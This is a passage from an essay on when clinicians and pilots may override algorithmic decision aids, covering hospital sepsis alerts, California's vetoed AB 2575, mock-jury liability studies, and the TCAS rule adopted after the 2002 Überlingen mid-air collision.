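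Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, similarly disagreed with a sepsis alert about a patient with leukaemia. Leukaemia can raise the white blood cell count much as an infection does, and Beebe was sure the patient did not have sepsis. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but she told Lisa Bannon of the Wall Street Journal (*When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You*, 2023) that she would face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood rather than override the alert, and the patient did not have sepsis. Beebe was also a representative of the California Nurses Association, a union that later co-sponsored AB 2575.

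In both hospitals the nurse could object, but it took a doctor to change the treatment. This is partly because nurses generally carry out treatment orders rather than write them. But under California's nursing regulations, nurses should also act as the patient's advocate, which includes trying to change decisions that are against the patient's interests. A nurse who follows, without objecting, an alert she believes is wrong may therefore be failing in her duty too.

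Duke University Hospital used a different arrangement for its own system, Sepsis Watch. Nurses on a separate rapid-response team received the alerts and phoned a doctor in the emergency department, who decided whether to treat. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how much tact these calls required, because the nurses had to persuade a doctor who had already seen the patient to take a computer's warning seriously. Hart, by contrast, needed a doctor to set an alert aside.

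Surveys by nurses' unions are the only indication of how common these conflicts are. In 2023, National Nurses United surveyed 1,042 nurses about algorithms at work, and Bannon reports that 24% said one had prompted them to make a choice they thought was bad for patients. Of that group, 17% said they could override it, 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% (fewer than 80 nurses) said they could not override it at all. In a 2024 survey of 2,300 members, 29% said they could not override AI with their own judgement, according to Healthcare Brew. Nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to answer either survey.

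### Why a hospital might insist on the test but not the fluids

Sepsis alerts are often wrong. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model from Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and it missed two-thirds of all patients with sepsis. Epic has since revised the model, and other systems do better.

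A low hit rate alone doesn't show that nurses should ignore the alerts. Let *q* be the chance that an alert is wrong, *M* the harm from leaving sepsis untreated and *F* the harm from acting on a false alarm. Ignoring the alert is better for the patient when

q × F > (1 − q) × M, or q > M / (M + F).

A needless blood test does little harm. If *M* is 100 and *F* is 1 for the test, the nurse should skip it only when she is more than 99% sure that the alert is wrong. A large dose of fluids may seriously harm a dialysis patient. If *F* is 50 for the fluids, she should hold them back once she is 67% sure that the alert is wrong. With an alert that is wrong 88% of the time, she should therefore do the test but hold back the fluids. A hospital could reasonably make the test hard to refuse and leave the fluids to the clinician's judgement, but a protocol that attaches both to the same alert does not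 allow this.

Responding slowly to an alert may also increase deaths. At five hospitals that used the TREWS system, Adams and colleagues (2022) compared sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert waited longer. After adjustment for differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group. The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients who got a quick response may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

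Doctors face far fewer obstacles when they dismiss a warning about a drug they are prescribing. They can usually click past it and, at most, choose a reason from a list. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that prescribers had dismissed 53% of about 157,000 such warnings. The researchers reviewed a sample of the dismissals and judged only about half to be appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy warnings but 12% for warnings to adjust a dose for poor kidney function. An override right that takes little effort to use can therefore produce many bad overrides, especially when most warnings are a nuisance and people get used to dismissing them.

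### What AB 2575 would have changed

Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), declares it state policy that people who provide direct patient care be free to use their professional judgement. The bill would have barred employers from retaliating against them "based solely" on their having overridden or relied on decision support.

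The ban covered reliance as well as overrides, so it would have reduced the blame both for wrongly following the algorithm and for wrongly overriding it. Many other protections would push staff towards one or the other.

The word "solely" would have limited the protection, because a hospital with another complaint about a worker could have argued that the override was not its only reason for acting against them. Employers often have more than one complaint. Amber Lynch, whom naviHealth fired, had missed paperwork deadlines as well as her length-of-stay target.

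Staff would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow the employer's written policies. The legislators saw that a hospital could evade the ban by writing a policy that required nurses to obey the software, so they excluded from those policies any that required staff to accept the output, defer to it or refrain from overriding it.

It is unclear how that exception would have applied to Beebe, whose hospital let her override an alert if a doctor approved. The hospital could have argued that this was an ordinary rule about who makes treatment decisions. Beebe could have replied that the rule forced her to defer to the alert until she found a doctor who agreed with her. The Labor Commissioner, the state official who handles complaints about pay and retaliation, would have had to settle such disputes. The commissioner could have investigated, ordered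 temporary relief, issued citations and sued employers.

Another part of the bill dealt with lawsuits by patients. Suppose a tool wrongly classes a patient as low risk, a nurse accepts this and the patient dies. If the family sues the company that made the tool, the company might argue that the nurse should have caught the mistake, and that her failure was a "superseding cause", a later event that ends the responsibility of whoever made the earlier mistake. AB 2575 would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the tool from making this argument.

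Under the bill, the company could still have blamed the nurse for part of the harm. If a jury had found the company 60% at fault and the nurse 40%, the company would have remained responsible for its 60%, whereas a successful superseding-cause defence would have cleared it completely. The company could also have shown the jury its warnings and disclaimers, and argued that the tool did not cause the death.

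This clause might have changed fewer verdicts than either side expected. Courts usually treat someone's later carelessness as a superseding cause only if it was hard to foresee, and it is fairly easy to foresee that a busy nurse will accept a computer's output. Hospitals are also generally liable for the negligence of the nurses they employ, so a hospital can rarely escape liability by blaming a nurse. The clause would have mattered most to software companies, which California already bars from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

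### How the bill shrank

Earlier versions of the bill required staff to be told that they could override the software, but the legislature narrowed that notice and then dropped it from the final bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of the April bill, health facilities and doctors' offices would have had to give staff and affected patients a long description of each tool, including its inputs, its known risks, how its developer had tested it and a notice about overriding.

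| Version | Notice about overriding | Other information about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Staff may override if they judge it appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law | Full description, for staff and affected patients |
| 23 April | Much the same, and also where necessary to meet the standard of care | Written description, for staff |
| 11 June | Staff may override if necessary to meet the standard of care or comply with the law | Written description, for staff |
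| 18 June | None | List of tools and a shorter description, for staff who ask |
| Final | None | None |

The change on 11 June from "appropriate" to "necessary" made the wording much stricter. A nurse often thinks another course would be somewhat better for a patient without believing that the recommended one would be negligent. The April wording, which the California State Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026) summarises, covered her, but the 11 June wording probably did not. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), the version of 18 June, removed the notice and a clause that would have made violations a form of unfair competition.

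The bill also lost two provisions that were in its early April version. One banned employers from using technology to replace a worker's professional judgement, and the other declared that staff should not be penalised for relying in good faith on tools their employer had chosen. The committee's summary of the retaliation ban at that stage does not include the word "solely", but the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the 23 April version does.

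The legislature also narrowed the range of tools covered. The early definition of decision support included algorithms based on clinical guidelines, and the retaliation ban applied to almost any hardware or software used in care. The final version covered only artificial intelligence that aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. Many sepsis alerts use fixed rules, such as a high temperature with a fast heartbeat. A hospital could have argued that these are not AI, so a nurse who overrode one might have had no protection, even though it makes little difference to the nurse whether an alert comes from a fixed rule or a trained model.

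Even the narrower bill nearly failed. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) records that the Senate voted 18 to 10 in favour on 28 August, three short of the 21 votes needed in the 40-member chamber. Senators agreed to vote again, amended the bill the same day and passed it on 31 August. The Assembly then approved the changes by 51 votes to 16.

### The arguments of nurses, hospitals and doctors

The bill's supporters thought health workers were blamed whichever way they decided. Ortega told the privacy committee that employers press staff to defer to systems that may be "opaque, erroneous, or systemically biased", and that staff risk professional and legal blame when they follow a recommendation that turns out badly. The California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026), a fact sheet for legislators, also argued that those who build and deploy the tools should be held responsible for the harm they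 cause.

The opponents included the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, as well as hospitals, health insurers and the state Chamber of Commerce. Their joint letter to senators, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), described decision support as the latest in a series of aids for trained staff and denied that health providers use AI to make care decisions. If the opponents are right, a hospital would lose little by promising not to punish overrides. But Hart's and Beebe's accounts suggest that the protocol around a tool can leave a nurse with little choice, even when the tool is officially an aid.

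The hospitals had a better argument about patient safety. The California Hospital Association objects in its *Bill Tracker* that the bill would have prevented a hospital from taking action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". This is overstated, because the final text kept the duty to meet the standard of care and a hospital could have disciplined a nurse for breaching it. But the negligent act would often be the override itself. If a nurse dismissed a correct sepsis alert and the patient died, the hospital would have had to show that it was punishing her for poor care and not for disagreeing with the software. That is a real burden, though employers carry a similar one under most laws against retaliation.

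Doctors had reasons of their own to object, even though the bill would have protected those who were employees. Many California doctors own their practices, so they would have had to supply descriptions of each tool and, under the June version, answer to the medical board if they didn't. They could also have been sued as people who "selected" or "deployed" software. The final text removed much of this problem by dropping the descriptions and exempting individual clinicians from the superseding-cause clause in malpractice suits.

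### The veto and the law that Newsom signed

Newsom said he vetoed the bill because its ban on retaliation would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond that office's expertise. The physician Azra Bihorac, who summarises his message in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), points out that it does not discuss the clause on patients' lawsuits, so Newsom's view of that clause is unknown.

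The legislators had tried to deal with the problem. Under the final text, the commissioner would have had to decide only why the employer had acted, not whether the nurse had met the standard of care, and the findings would not have settled a malpractice suit or a licensing case. Judging the employer's motive sometimes takes no medical knowledge, for example if a hospital punished the one nurse who overrode an alert and ignored the same lapse by others. In harder cases, the hospital would say that the override was dangerous, and the commissioner would struggle to judge whether the hospital believed this without some idea of whether it was true. Newsom's objection therefore has some force, but it supports giving the commissioner medical advice, or sending complaints to another body, as much as it supports having no protection.

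California already bars health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care, so a nurse who reports a bad alert has some protection. National Nurses United therefore went too far when it said the veto gave hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI (quoted by Targeted News Service). It is less certain whether the state's protection extends to a nurse who overrides an alert without reporting it.

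AB 1979, by Assemblymember Mia Bonta, requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed clinician's independent professional judgement when decision support informs care. According to Bihorac, it also bars AI from independently performing work that legally requires a licence, and brings health chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law. Bonta said in a National Nurses United press release that professionals would "retain the ability to exercise professional judgment".

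AB 1979 puts the duty on the facility, which is an improvement on leaving each nurse to defend her own judgement. A hospital that ordered its staff always to obey an alert would probably be breaking the law. It is much less clear what else counts as a reasonable step. A sentence in the staff handbook might be enough, or the hospital might have to make sure that a nurse who disagrees can reach a doctor quickly. AB 1979 also lacks AB 2575's protection for clinicians who get into trouble for using their own judgement. Of the four things an operator needs, AB 1979 helps mainly with permission, while AB 2575 was about backing.

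Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills unions had prioritised that session, including limits on using AI to fire people. Both of the bills he vetoed would have protected health workers.

### What nurses' contracts provide

Nurses have also bargained for protection directly. At Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh, about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners ratified a contract on 26 October 2026 that runs until October 2029. Goldstein (2026) reports in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* that the contract includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, "to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment". This phrase describes the purpose of the agreement, not its terms. How much the agreement helps nurses will depend on whether the hospital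 promised not to discipline them for overrides or only to respect their judgement in general.

Several New York hospitals made similar promises earlier in the year. More than 4,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian went on strike and reached a tentative deal in February that included AI safeguards for the first time, according to Fortune (2026). Nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified contracts with such safeguards the same month, as AJMC (2026) reports.

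Other agreements give staff influence over which tools a hospital adopts. Nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital won the right to review AI before the hospital introduces it, which their union, NYSNA, calls a first for nurses' contracts in New York State. Kaiser Permanente, a large California-based health system, reached a broader agreement with an alliance of its unions in 2025. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026), a report from the MIT Sloan School of Management, calls the agreement the first comprehensive effort of its kind by a major healthcare employer. The report also notes that participants had different ideas of what "inception" meant. The difference matters because workers who join when a hospital first considers a tool can help decide what it is for, while those who join after the purchase can mostly only comment on the training.

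A right to review a tool in advance and a right to override it later solve different problems. Nurses who review a sepsis alert before it goes live might notice that it ignores dialysis, and if the alert is fixed, nobody has to override it for that reason. But no review will anticipate every patient, so clinicians will still need to override the alert in some cases.

A union contract that never mentions AI may still protect a nurse who overrides it. Most American union contracts let employers discipline staff only for "just cause" and send disputes to an outside arbitrator, so a nurse punished for an override can argue that it was reasonable. Arbitrators are seldom clinicians, but they regularly decide whether a hospital rightly disciplined someone for a clinical mistake, after hearing from people who know the work. This weakens Newsom's objection to letting the Labor Commissioner rule on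 similar disputes. Nurses without a union have no such procedure.

### How mock juries judge doctors who disagree with AI

Neither a contract nor AB 2575 would stop a patient from suing a clinician. A patient who sues for malpractice must show that the clinician fell below the standard of care (roughly what a reasonably competent colleague would have done) and that this caused harm. Researchers have studied how an AI's advice changes the public's view of such cases by asking people to decide invented ones.

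In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) describe an early experiment of this kind with 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a story in which an AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one, and a doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version, and participants then judged the doctor's decision.

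When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not protect doctors in the same way. Participants seem to have cared both whether doctors gave standard care and whether they followed the AI's advice, and doctors were safest when they did both.

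Hart's position was close to the least safe. The alert and the hospital's protocol both recommended the usual treatment for sepsis, and he wanted to depart from it. His reason was excellent, because that treatment is meant to be adjusted for someone on dialysis, and an expert witness would have explained this in a real trial. But when a nurse in his place has to decide, before any trial, she may see only that she is about to reject both the software and the protocol.

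In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied a more common kind of disagreement. Their 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer on a scan, and whose patient then sued. Some read that no AI was involved, some that an AI had also missed the problem, and some that the AI had flagged it but the radiologist had disagreed. Two other groups were also told how often the AI makes mistakes.

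| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI also missed it; only 1% of the scans it clears have the disease | 34% | 56% |
| AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |
| AI flagged it; half of its flags are false alarms | 49% | 73% |

Radiologists who overrode a correct flag fared clearly worse than those who worked without AI, by 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer. Radiologists whose AI had made the same mistake fared only slightly better than those without AI, and the differences could be due to chance. Agreeing with the AI therefore gave little protection unless participants also heard how rarely it misses anything. Kentucky's judges seem to have gained more protection from their legislature's recommendation, perhaps because a patient can sue a radiologist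 personally and a judge is immune from such suits.

Information about false alarms helped the radiologist a great deal in the brain bleed case, but its effect in the cancer case was small enough that it could be due to chance. Such information plausibly matters because someone who hears only that the AI was right this time may assume that it usually is.

### What this means for a clinician deciding whether to override

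The percentages suggest that fear of lawsuits will have too small an effect to make doctors obey AI. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a flag may miss a bleed and lose a lawsuit, whereas one who wrongly accepts a flag orders another scan that finds nothing, and patients rarely sue over that. Radiologists have always had more to fear from missing a disease than from raising a false alarm, with or without AI.

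The earlier illustration can show how much the AI adds. Suppose that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, with a loss of 10 each, that losing a lawsuit costs the radiologist a further 20, and that every missed bleed reaches a jury. Using the shares from the brain bleed case, a radiologist working without AI should call a scan clear only if the chance that it really is clear exceeds

(10 + 0.56 × 20) / (20 + 0.56 × 20) ≈ 68%.

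The threshold rises to 71% if the AI has flagged the scan and is 67% if it has found nothing. The losses are invented, but the three thresholds stay close together for other plausible values too. The threat of a lawsuit makes the radiologist cautious in every case, and the AI's flag adds only a little more caution. A flag should also change the radiologist's estimate of how likely a bleed is.

Radiologists may not see it that way. They are likely to remember a colleague who lost a case after dismissing a correct flag, and may not think about how the colleague would have fared without the AI. If they overestimate the extra legal risk, they will accept too many false alarms, and patients will have more needless scans and procedures.

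The mock juries probably exaggerate how often doctors lose. Participants read a short summary alone, without expert witnesses, a judge's instructions or discussion with other jurors. More than half sided with the patient even when no AI was involved, whereas doctors win most malpractice cases decided by real American juries. The differences between the groups are more informative than the share siding with the patient in any one group, but a good expert witness could reduce those differences too. Both experiments also concern doctors. A nurse who overrides an alert against her hospital's protocol might fare worse, because the patient's lawyer could show the jury the rule she broke.

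If jurors judge an override more fairly once they know how often a tool is wrong, clinicians need access to that information. AB 2575 originally required hospitals to give staff a summary of each tool's testing, performance and known limitations, which a radiologist or nurse could have presented in court. But it asked only for "qualitative" measures of performance, so a hospital might have left out the share of alerts that are false. Legislators and lobbyists mostly treated these disclosures as paperwork, and the bill no longer included them by the final vote.

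## Collision-avoidance commands in the cockpit

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard computer that directs pilots away from other aircraft. An airline crew has about 35 seconds to act on a TCAS command. International rules previously let pilots use their own judgement about whether to follow these commands. In 2002, under those rules, two aircraft collided after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed an air traffic controller, and 71 people died. Since 2003, the rules have required pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller orders the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

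### From the radio signal to the command

TCAS sends out radio queries, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. It calculates another aircraft's distance from the time a reply takes, and its direction with a directional antenna. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of the 2002 collision, explains that TCAS recalculates the time left until the closest approach every second. For two aircraft on a collision course, this is roughly the distance between them divided by the speed at which they are closing. In the 2002 collision, the commands came when the distance was 7.11 nautical miles and the closing speed about 710 knots:

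7.11 / 710 = 0.010 hours ≈ 36 seconds.

At cruising altitude, TCAS warns the crew of "traffic" about 48 seconds before the closest approach. If the aircraft will also pass too close vertically, it issues a command at about 35 seconds. The two aircraft's computers exchange data so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The command is officially called a "resolution advisory", though it is now less optional than the name suggests.

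In its basic form, TCAS does not move the controls, unlike the automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX. The pilot has five seconds to react and should then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. The table shows roughly how far apart two aircraft would be after 35 seconds if they started at the same altitude and any pilot who climbed or descended did so at that rate.

| What the crews do | Vertical gap after 35 seconds |
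|---|---|
| Both follow their commands | 1,400 feet |
| One follows and the other stays level | 700 feet |
| One follows and the other does the opposite | 0 feet |

Ignoring a collision-avoidance command halves the vertical separation that the two aircraft would gain if both crews obeyed. Manoeuvring against the command is more dangerous because the aircraft then moves in the same direction as the one whose crew is obeying, so they gain no separation.

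### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles near the German town of Überlingen. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both, and his only colleague on the shift had gone to rest. He was working at two screens and trying to arrange another aircraft's landing by phone, but the phone system had failed. Maintenance had also disabled the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried 11 times to phone him.

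| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 43 | | | Orders the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS command: descend. The captain obeys | TCAS command: climb. The crew has just begun to descend | |
| 29 | | Crew accepts the controller's repeated order | Repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS command: increase descent | | |
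| 19 | | | Tells the Tupolev that the traffic is to its right, when it is to its left |
| 13 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | | Does not hear the report |
| 8 | | TCAS command: increase climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The controller's order was late but might have prevented the collision by itself. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The TCAS commands would also have prevented the collision if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS.

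TCAS could reverse its commands when a crew did the opposite of what it was told, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in altitude in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev were descending at almost the same rate and never met that condition.

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned role on this flight, pointed out during the descent that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor in charge replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot mentioned the command again eight seconds before the collision, but nobody acted on it. The BFU suggests that the instructor may have trusted the controller more than TCAS, or may not have known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite command. It also thinks the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller's order had not come first.

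### Contradictory rules and missing training

The instructor's decision is easier to understand given the guidance available to the crew. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had warned against manoeuvring opposite to a command, but put the warning in a mainly technical annex. Its operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. An ICAO spokesman confirmed after the collision that the captain had full authority to choose, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008).

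The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which could mean that the controller came first. According to the Tupolev's manual, the most important way to avoid a collision was to keep a lookout and follow the controller's instructions correctly. But the manual also banned any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS command. A pilot could not obey both rules when the controller ordered a descent and TCAS commanded a climb.

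The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had learned about it in class and in a real aircraft on the ground, because their operator had no simulator with TCAS. Russia did not require the system on domestic flights, so they rarely flew where it was compulsory. Simulator practice might have made the Tupolev crew quicker to obey, but even the Boeing crew's training had not covered a command that conflicted with a controller's order.

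The BFU named the controller's late order and the Tupolev's descent against the command as immediate causes. It blamed the contradictory rules and the night staffing in Zurich for making them possible. Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the control centre, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

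### The near-collision in Japan 17 months earlier

Almost the same thing had happened in daylight near the Japanese city of Yaizu on 31 January 2001. A controller noticed late that two Japan Airlines aircraft were on a collision course and ordered one of them, a Boeing 747, to descend. At the same moment, TCAS commanded the 747 to climb and the other aircraft, a DC-10, to descend. The 747's captain could see the DC-10's contrail and decided that following the controller would resolve the conflict. He also assumed the controller had taken the DC-10 into account. Both aircraft then descended towards each other until their pilots made violent last-second manoeuvres, according to EUROCONTROL's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022).

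The 747 passed about 130 feet below the DC-10. The manoeuvres injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously, but all 677 people on the two aircraft survived. If the 747's crew had followed their collision-avoidance command, the aircraft would have been at about 37,800 feet at the closest point, some 2,000 feet higher than it was.

Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission recommended that ICAO state explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS commands, and warn of the danger of manoeuvring in the opposite direction. The commission's final report was dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

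The Japanese case also shows why a clear view of the other aircraft is a poor reason to override TCAS. The investigators concluded that it is practically impossible to judge a distant aircraft's movement correctly at high speed and high altitude. At Überlingen the crews probably saw each other's lights, but in the dark they could not tell the other aircraft's altitude until it was too late.

### The rule since 2003

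ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, according to the encyclopedia article *2001 Japan Airlines mid-air incident*. The British version, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow a command from ACAS (ICAO's general name for systems like TCAS) immediately "unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft". They must do so even if the command conflicts with a controller's instruction, and they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

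This is the strictest kind of override right described earlier. The safety exception applies only to the duty to follow the command, not to the ban on doing the opposite, so a pilot who can't safely climb may stay level but may not descend. If an aircraft is already near its maximum altitude when it receives a command to climb, EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, advises pilots to "climb at least a little, but do not descend opposite to the RA", as quoted by FlightGlobal.

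The rule also removed a common exception. Just after Überlingen, Britain's aviation regulator still told pilots they could disregard a command if they had identified the other aircraft by sight and saw no need to change course (UK CAA, 2002). Some aircraft manuals kept similar wording long afterwards. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has warned that crews might read such manuals as permission to rely on what they see.

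A separate provision keeps the captain responsible for taking whatever action "will best avert collision" (UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*). The rule on TCAS is more specific, which makes it hard for a captain to argue that this provision permits a wider override. In the BFU's view, a crew facing a command also has no better information on which to decide.

### What the controller must do

Controllers normally have to keep aircraft apart, but once a pilot reports a TCAS command, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. The controller also stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller resumes this responsibility after acknowledging that the aircraft is back on its earlier clearance, or when the crew accepts a new one.

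ICAO had much the same rule for controllers before Überlingen, but it depended on the crew reporting the command by radio. The Boeing's crew did so 23 seconds after the command, because the captain was flying alone at first and the frequency was then busy. The BFU therefore recommended sending commands to controllers' screens automatically. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* still warns that controllers may not know about a command until someone reports it. Until TCAS issues a command, the controller's clearance takes precedence, and pilots may not use the traffic display to devise their own manoeuvre.

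These provisions protect pilots from blame for disobeying a controller. The manufacturer's guide had warned that "fear of later scrutiny by authorities" might make crews slow to respond to a collision-avoidance command, and a clear rule should reduce that fear. American guidance from 2001 had already stated that crews who did not respond took responsibility for the outcome.

### How often pilots comply

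Pilots often fail to follow collision-avoidance commands correctly, even with a clear rule and their own lives at stake. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski describe a EUROCONTROL study of radar data from nine million flight hours. They classed 38% of commands as followed and 58% as not followed or flown in the opposite direction. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots, puts the opposite responses alone at 34%.

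These figures include slow responses as well as deliberate refusals. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the command, though crews still flew almost a third of commands incorrectly. Compliance with commands to climb or descend was worse, never exceeding 30% however long the command lasted. About half of pilots did not climb or descend at the required rate, according to FlightGlobal, and up to 22% of responses were in the opposite direction.

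The percentages also depend on how compliance is measured. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, corrected some earlier results and added a second way of assessing compliance. Airbus, citing a EUROCONTROL study, says that crews fail to follow more than 40% of commands correctly. Pilots' own accounts suggest about 11%, perhaps because a pilot who climbs too slowly still remembers complying.

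Even an 11% rate of not following commands would be high for a system that relies on both crews complying. If each crew independently had an 11% chance of not complying, at least one would fail to comply in about 21% of encounters (1 − 0.89²). Most of these encounters would not end in a collision, because TCAS acts early and many of the aircraft would have missed each other anyway.

SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that the radar study did not examine why pilots failed to comply. In survey data, seeing the other aircraft accounted for more than 70% of the cases where crews disregarded a command without a valid reason. The 747's captain made the same mistake in 2001. Gaps in training are another likely cause. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* reports that only about 30% of training covers commands that take an aircraft through the other's altitude,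 which are rare but demanding. But only about 5% of the pilots who had not followed a command reported no TCAS training in the previous five years, so a complete lack of recent training explains few of the cases.

The radar study found about 50 aircraft a day flying for longer than permitted in a mode where TCAS gives traffic warnings but no avoidance commands. Their pilots have no command to follow or overrule, and they lose most of the system's protection.

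IATA, the airlines' trade association, advises airlines in *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material* to train pilots for these commands and check their responses in recorded flight data. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the command. This makes compliance the default and avoids slow or weak responses, which better rules can't prevent.

### How ACAS X calculates its commands

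TCAS follows a large set of hand-written rules. It projects each aircraft's current path forward and compares the result with fixed thresholds. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, instead calculates which command is likely to lead to the best outcome. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed its method for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and standards bodies published the specification for airliners in 2018.

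The designers describe a situation *s* by the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until they come close horizontally and any command already in force. They then build a model of how likely each possible next situation *s*′ is after each action *a*, since the other aircraft may level off or turn and pilots respond at different speeds. They also assign costs, with a very large one for a near-collision and small ones for disturbing the crew or changing a command. The expected cost of an action is

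Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where *C* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability of reaching *s*′ and *V* is the lowest expected cost from there onwards. A computer works backwards from the closest approach, solves this for every situation in advance and stores the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X does not know the exact situation because its sensors are imperfect. It therefore averages the stored costs over the situations that fit the readings, and picks the action with the lowest result.

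Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ACAS X assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a near-collision and 5 to a command. If a command would cut the risk of a near-collision from 0.1% to 0.01%, the expected penalty is 10 without the command and 1 + 5 = 6 with it, so ACAS X issues the command. If a command would cut the risk from 0.03% to 0.003%, the expected penalty is 3 without the command and 0.3 + 5 = 5.3 with it, so ACAS X doesn't issue one.

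In simulations, this method produced fewer needless commands than TCAS and reduced the risk of collision. Pilots might be more willing to obey commands if fewer of them were needless. But the method depends on an accurate model of how pilots respond. Designers can allow for late responses, but the method can do little to protect a crew if the other aircraft's pilot keeps flying the wrong way.

Pilots have no broader right to override ACAS X than TCAS. The version for airliners gives the same kinds of commands as TCAS and coordinates with aircraft that still carry TCAS. It falls under the same ICAO standard, so the same duty and safety exception apply. Thirty-five seconds is also too short for a crew to check how the table produced a command.

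### Why a narrow override right suits this task

Overrides are limited here because time is short and because pilots usually can't judge an approaching aircraft better than TCAS. The shortage of time would not be enough by itself, since pilots who could judge better should use those few seconds to act on their own judgement. A controller whose radar picture updates only every several seconds usually can't judge better than TCAS either. At Überlingen, the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet when it had already descended about 400 feet.

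The need for coordination makes the case for requiring pilots to follow the command much stronger. A pilot may have a good reason to descend and still cause a collision, because the other crew is descending on the assumption that the pilot will climb. Bail judges don't face this problem, since one judge's decision to release a defendant does not make it dangerous for another judge to follow the algorithm.

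Engineers can also test collision avoidance unusually well. They can run millions of simulated encounters and compare the results with radar recordings, and everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. Nobody can test a bail algorithm this thoroughly, because there is no record of what jailed defendants would have done if released.

Obeying a needless TCAS command also does little harm, because the aircraft gently climbs or descends a few hundred feet and then returns to its course. The same is true of the blood test in a sepsis protocol, but not of the large dose of fluids or a needless stay in jail.

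The exception for safety still matters because TCAS has little information about the aircraft's own condition. It can't detect, for example, that a damaged engine makes a climb impossible. Australia's home-care assessors have less freedom than pilots because they have no override right at all, even though they have time to examine the person they are assessing. Giving one person more care also wouldn't create the collision risk that ignoring a TCAS command can.

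## Workplaces that measured what overrides gained or lost

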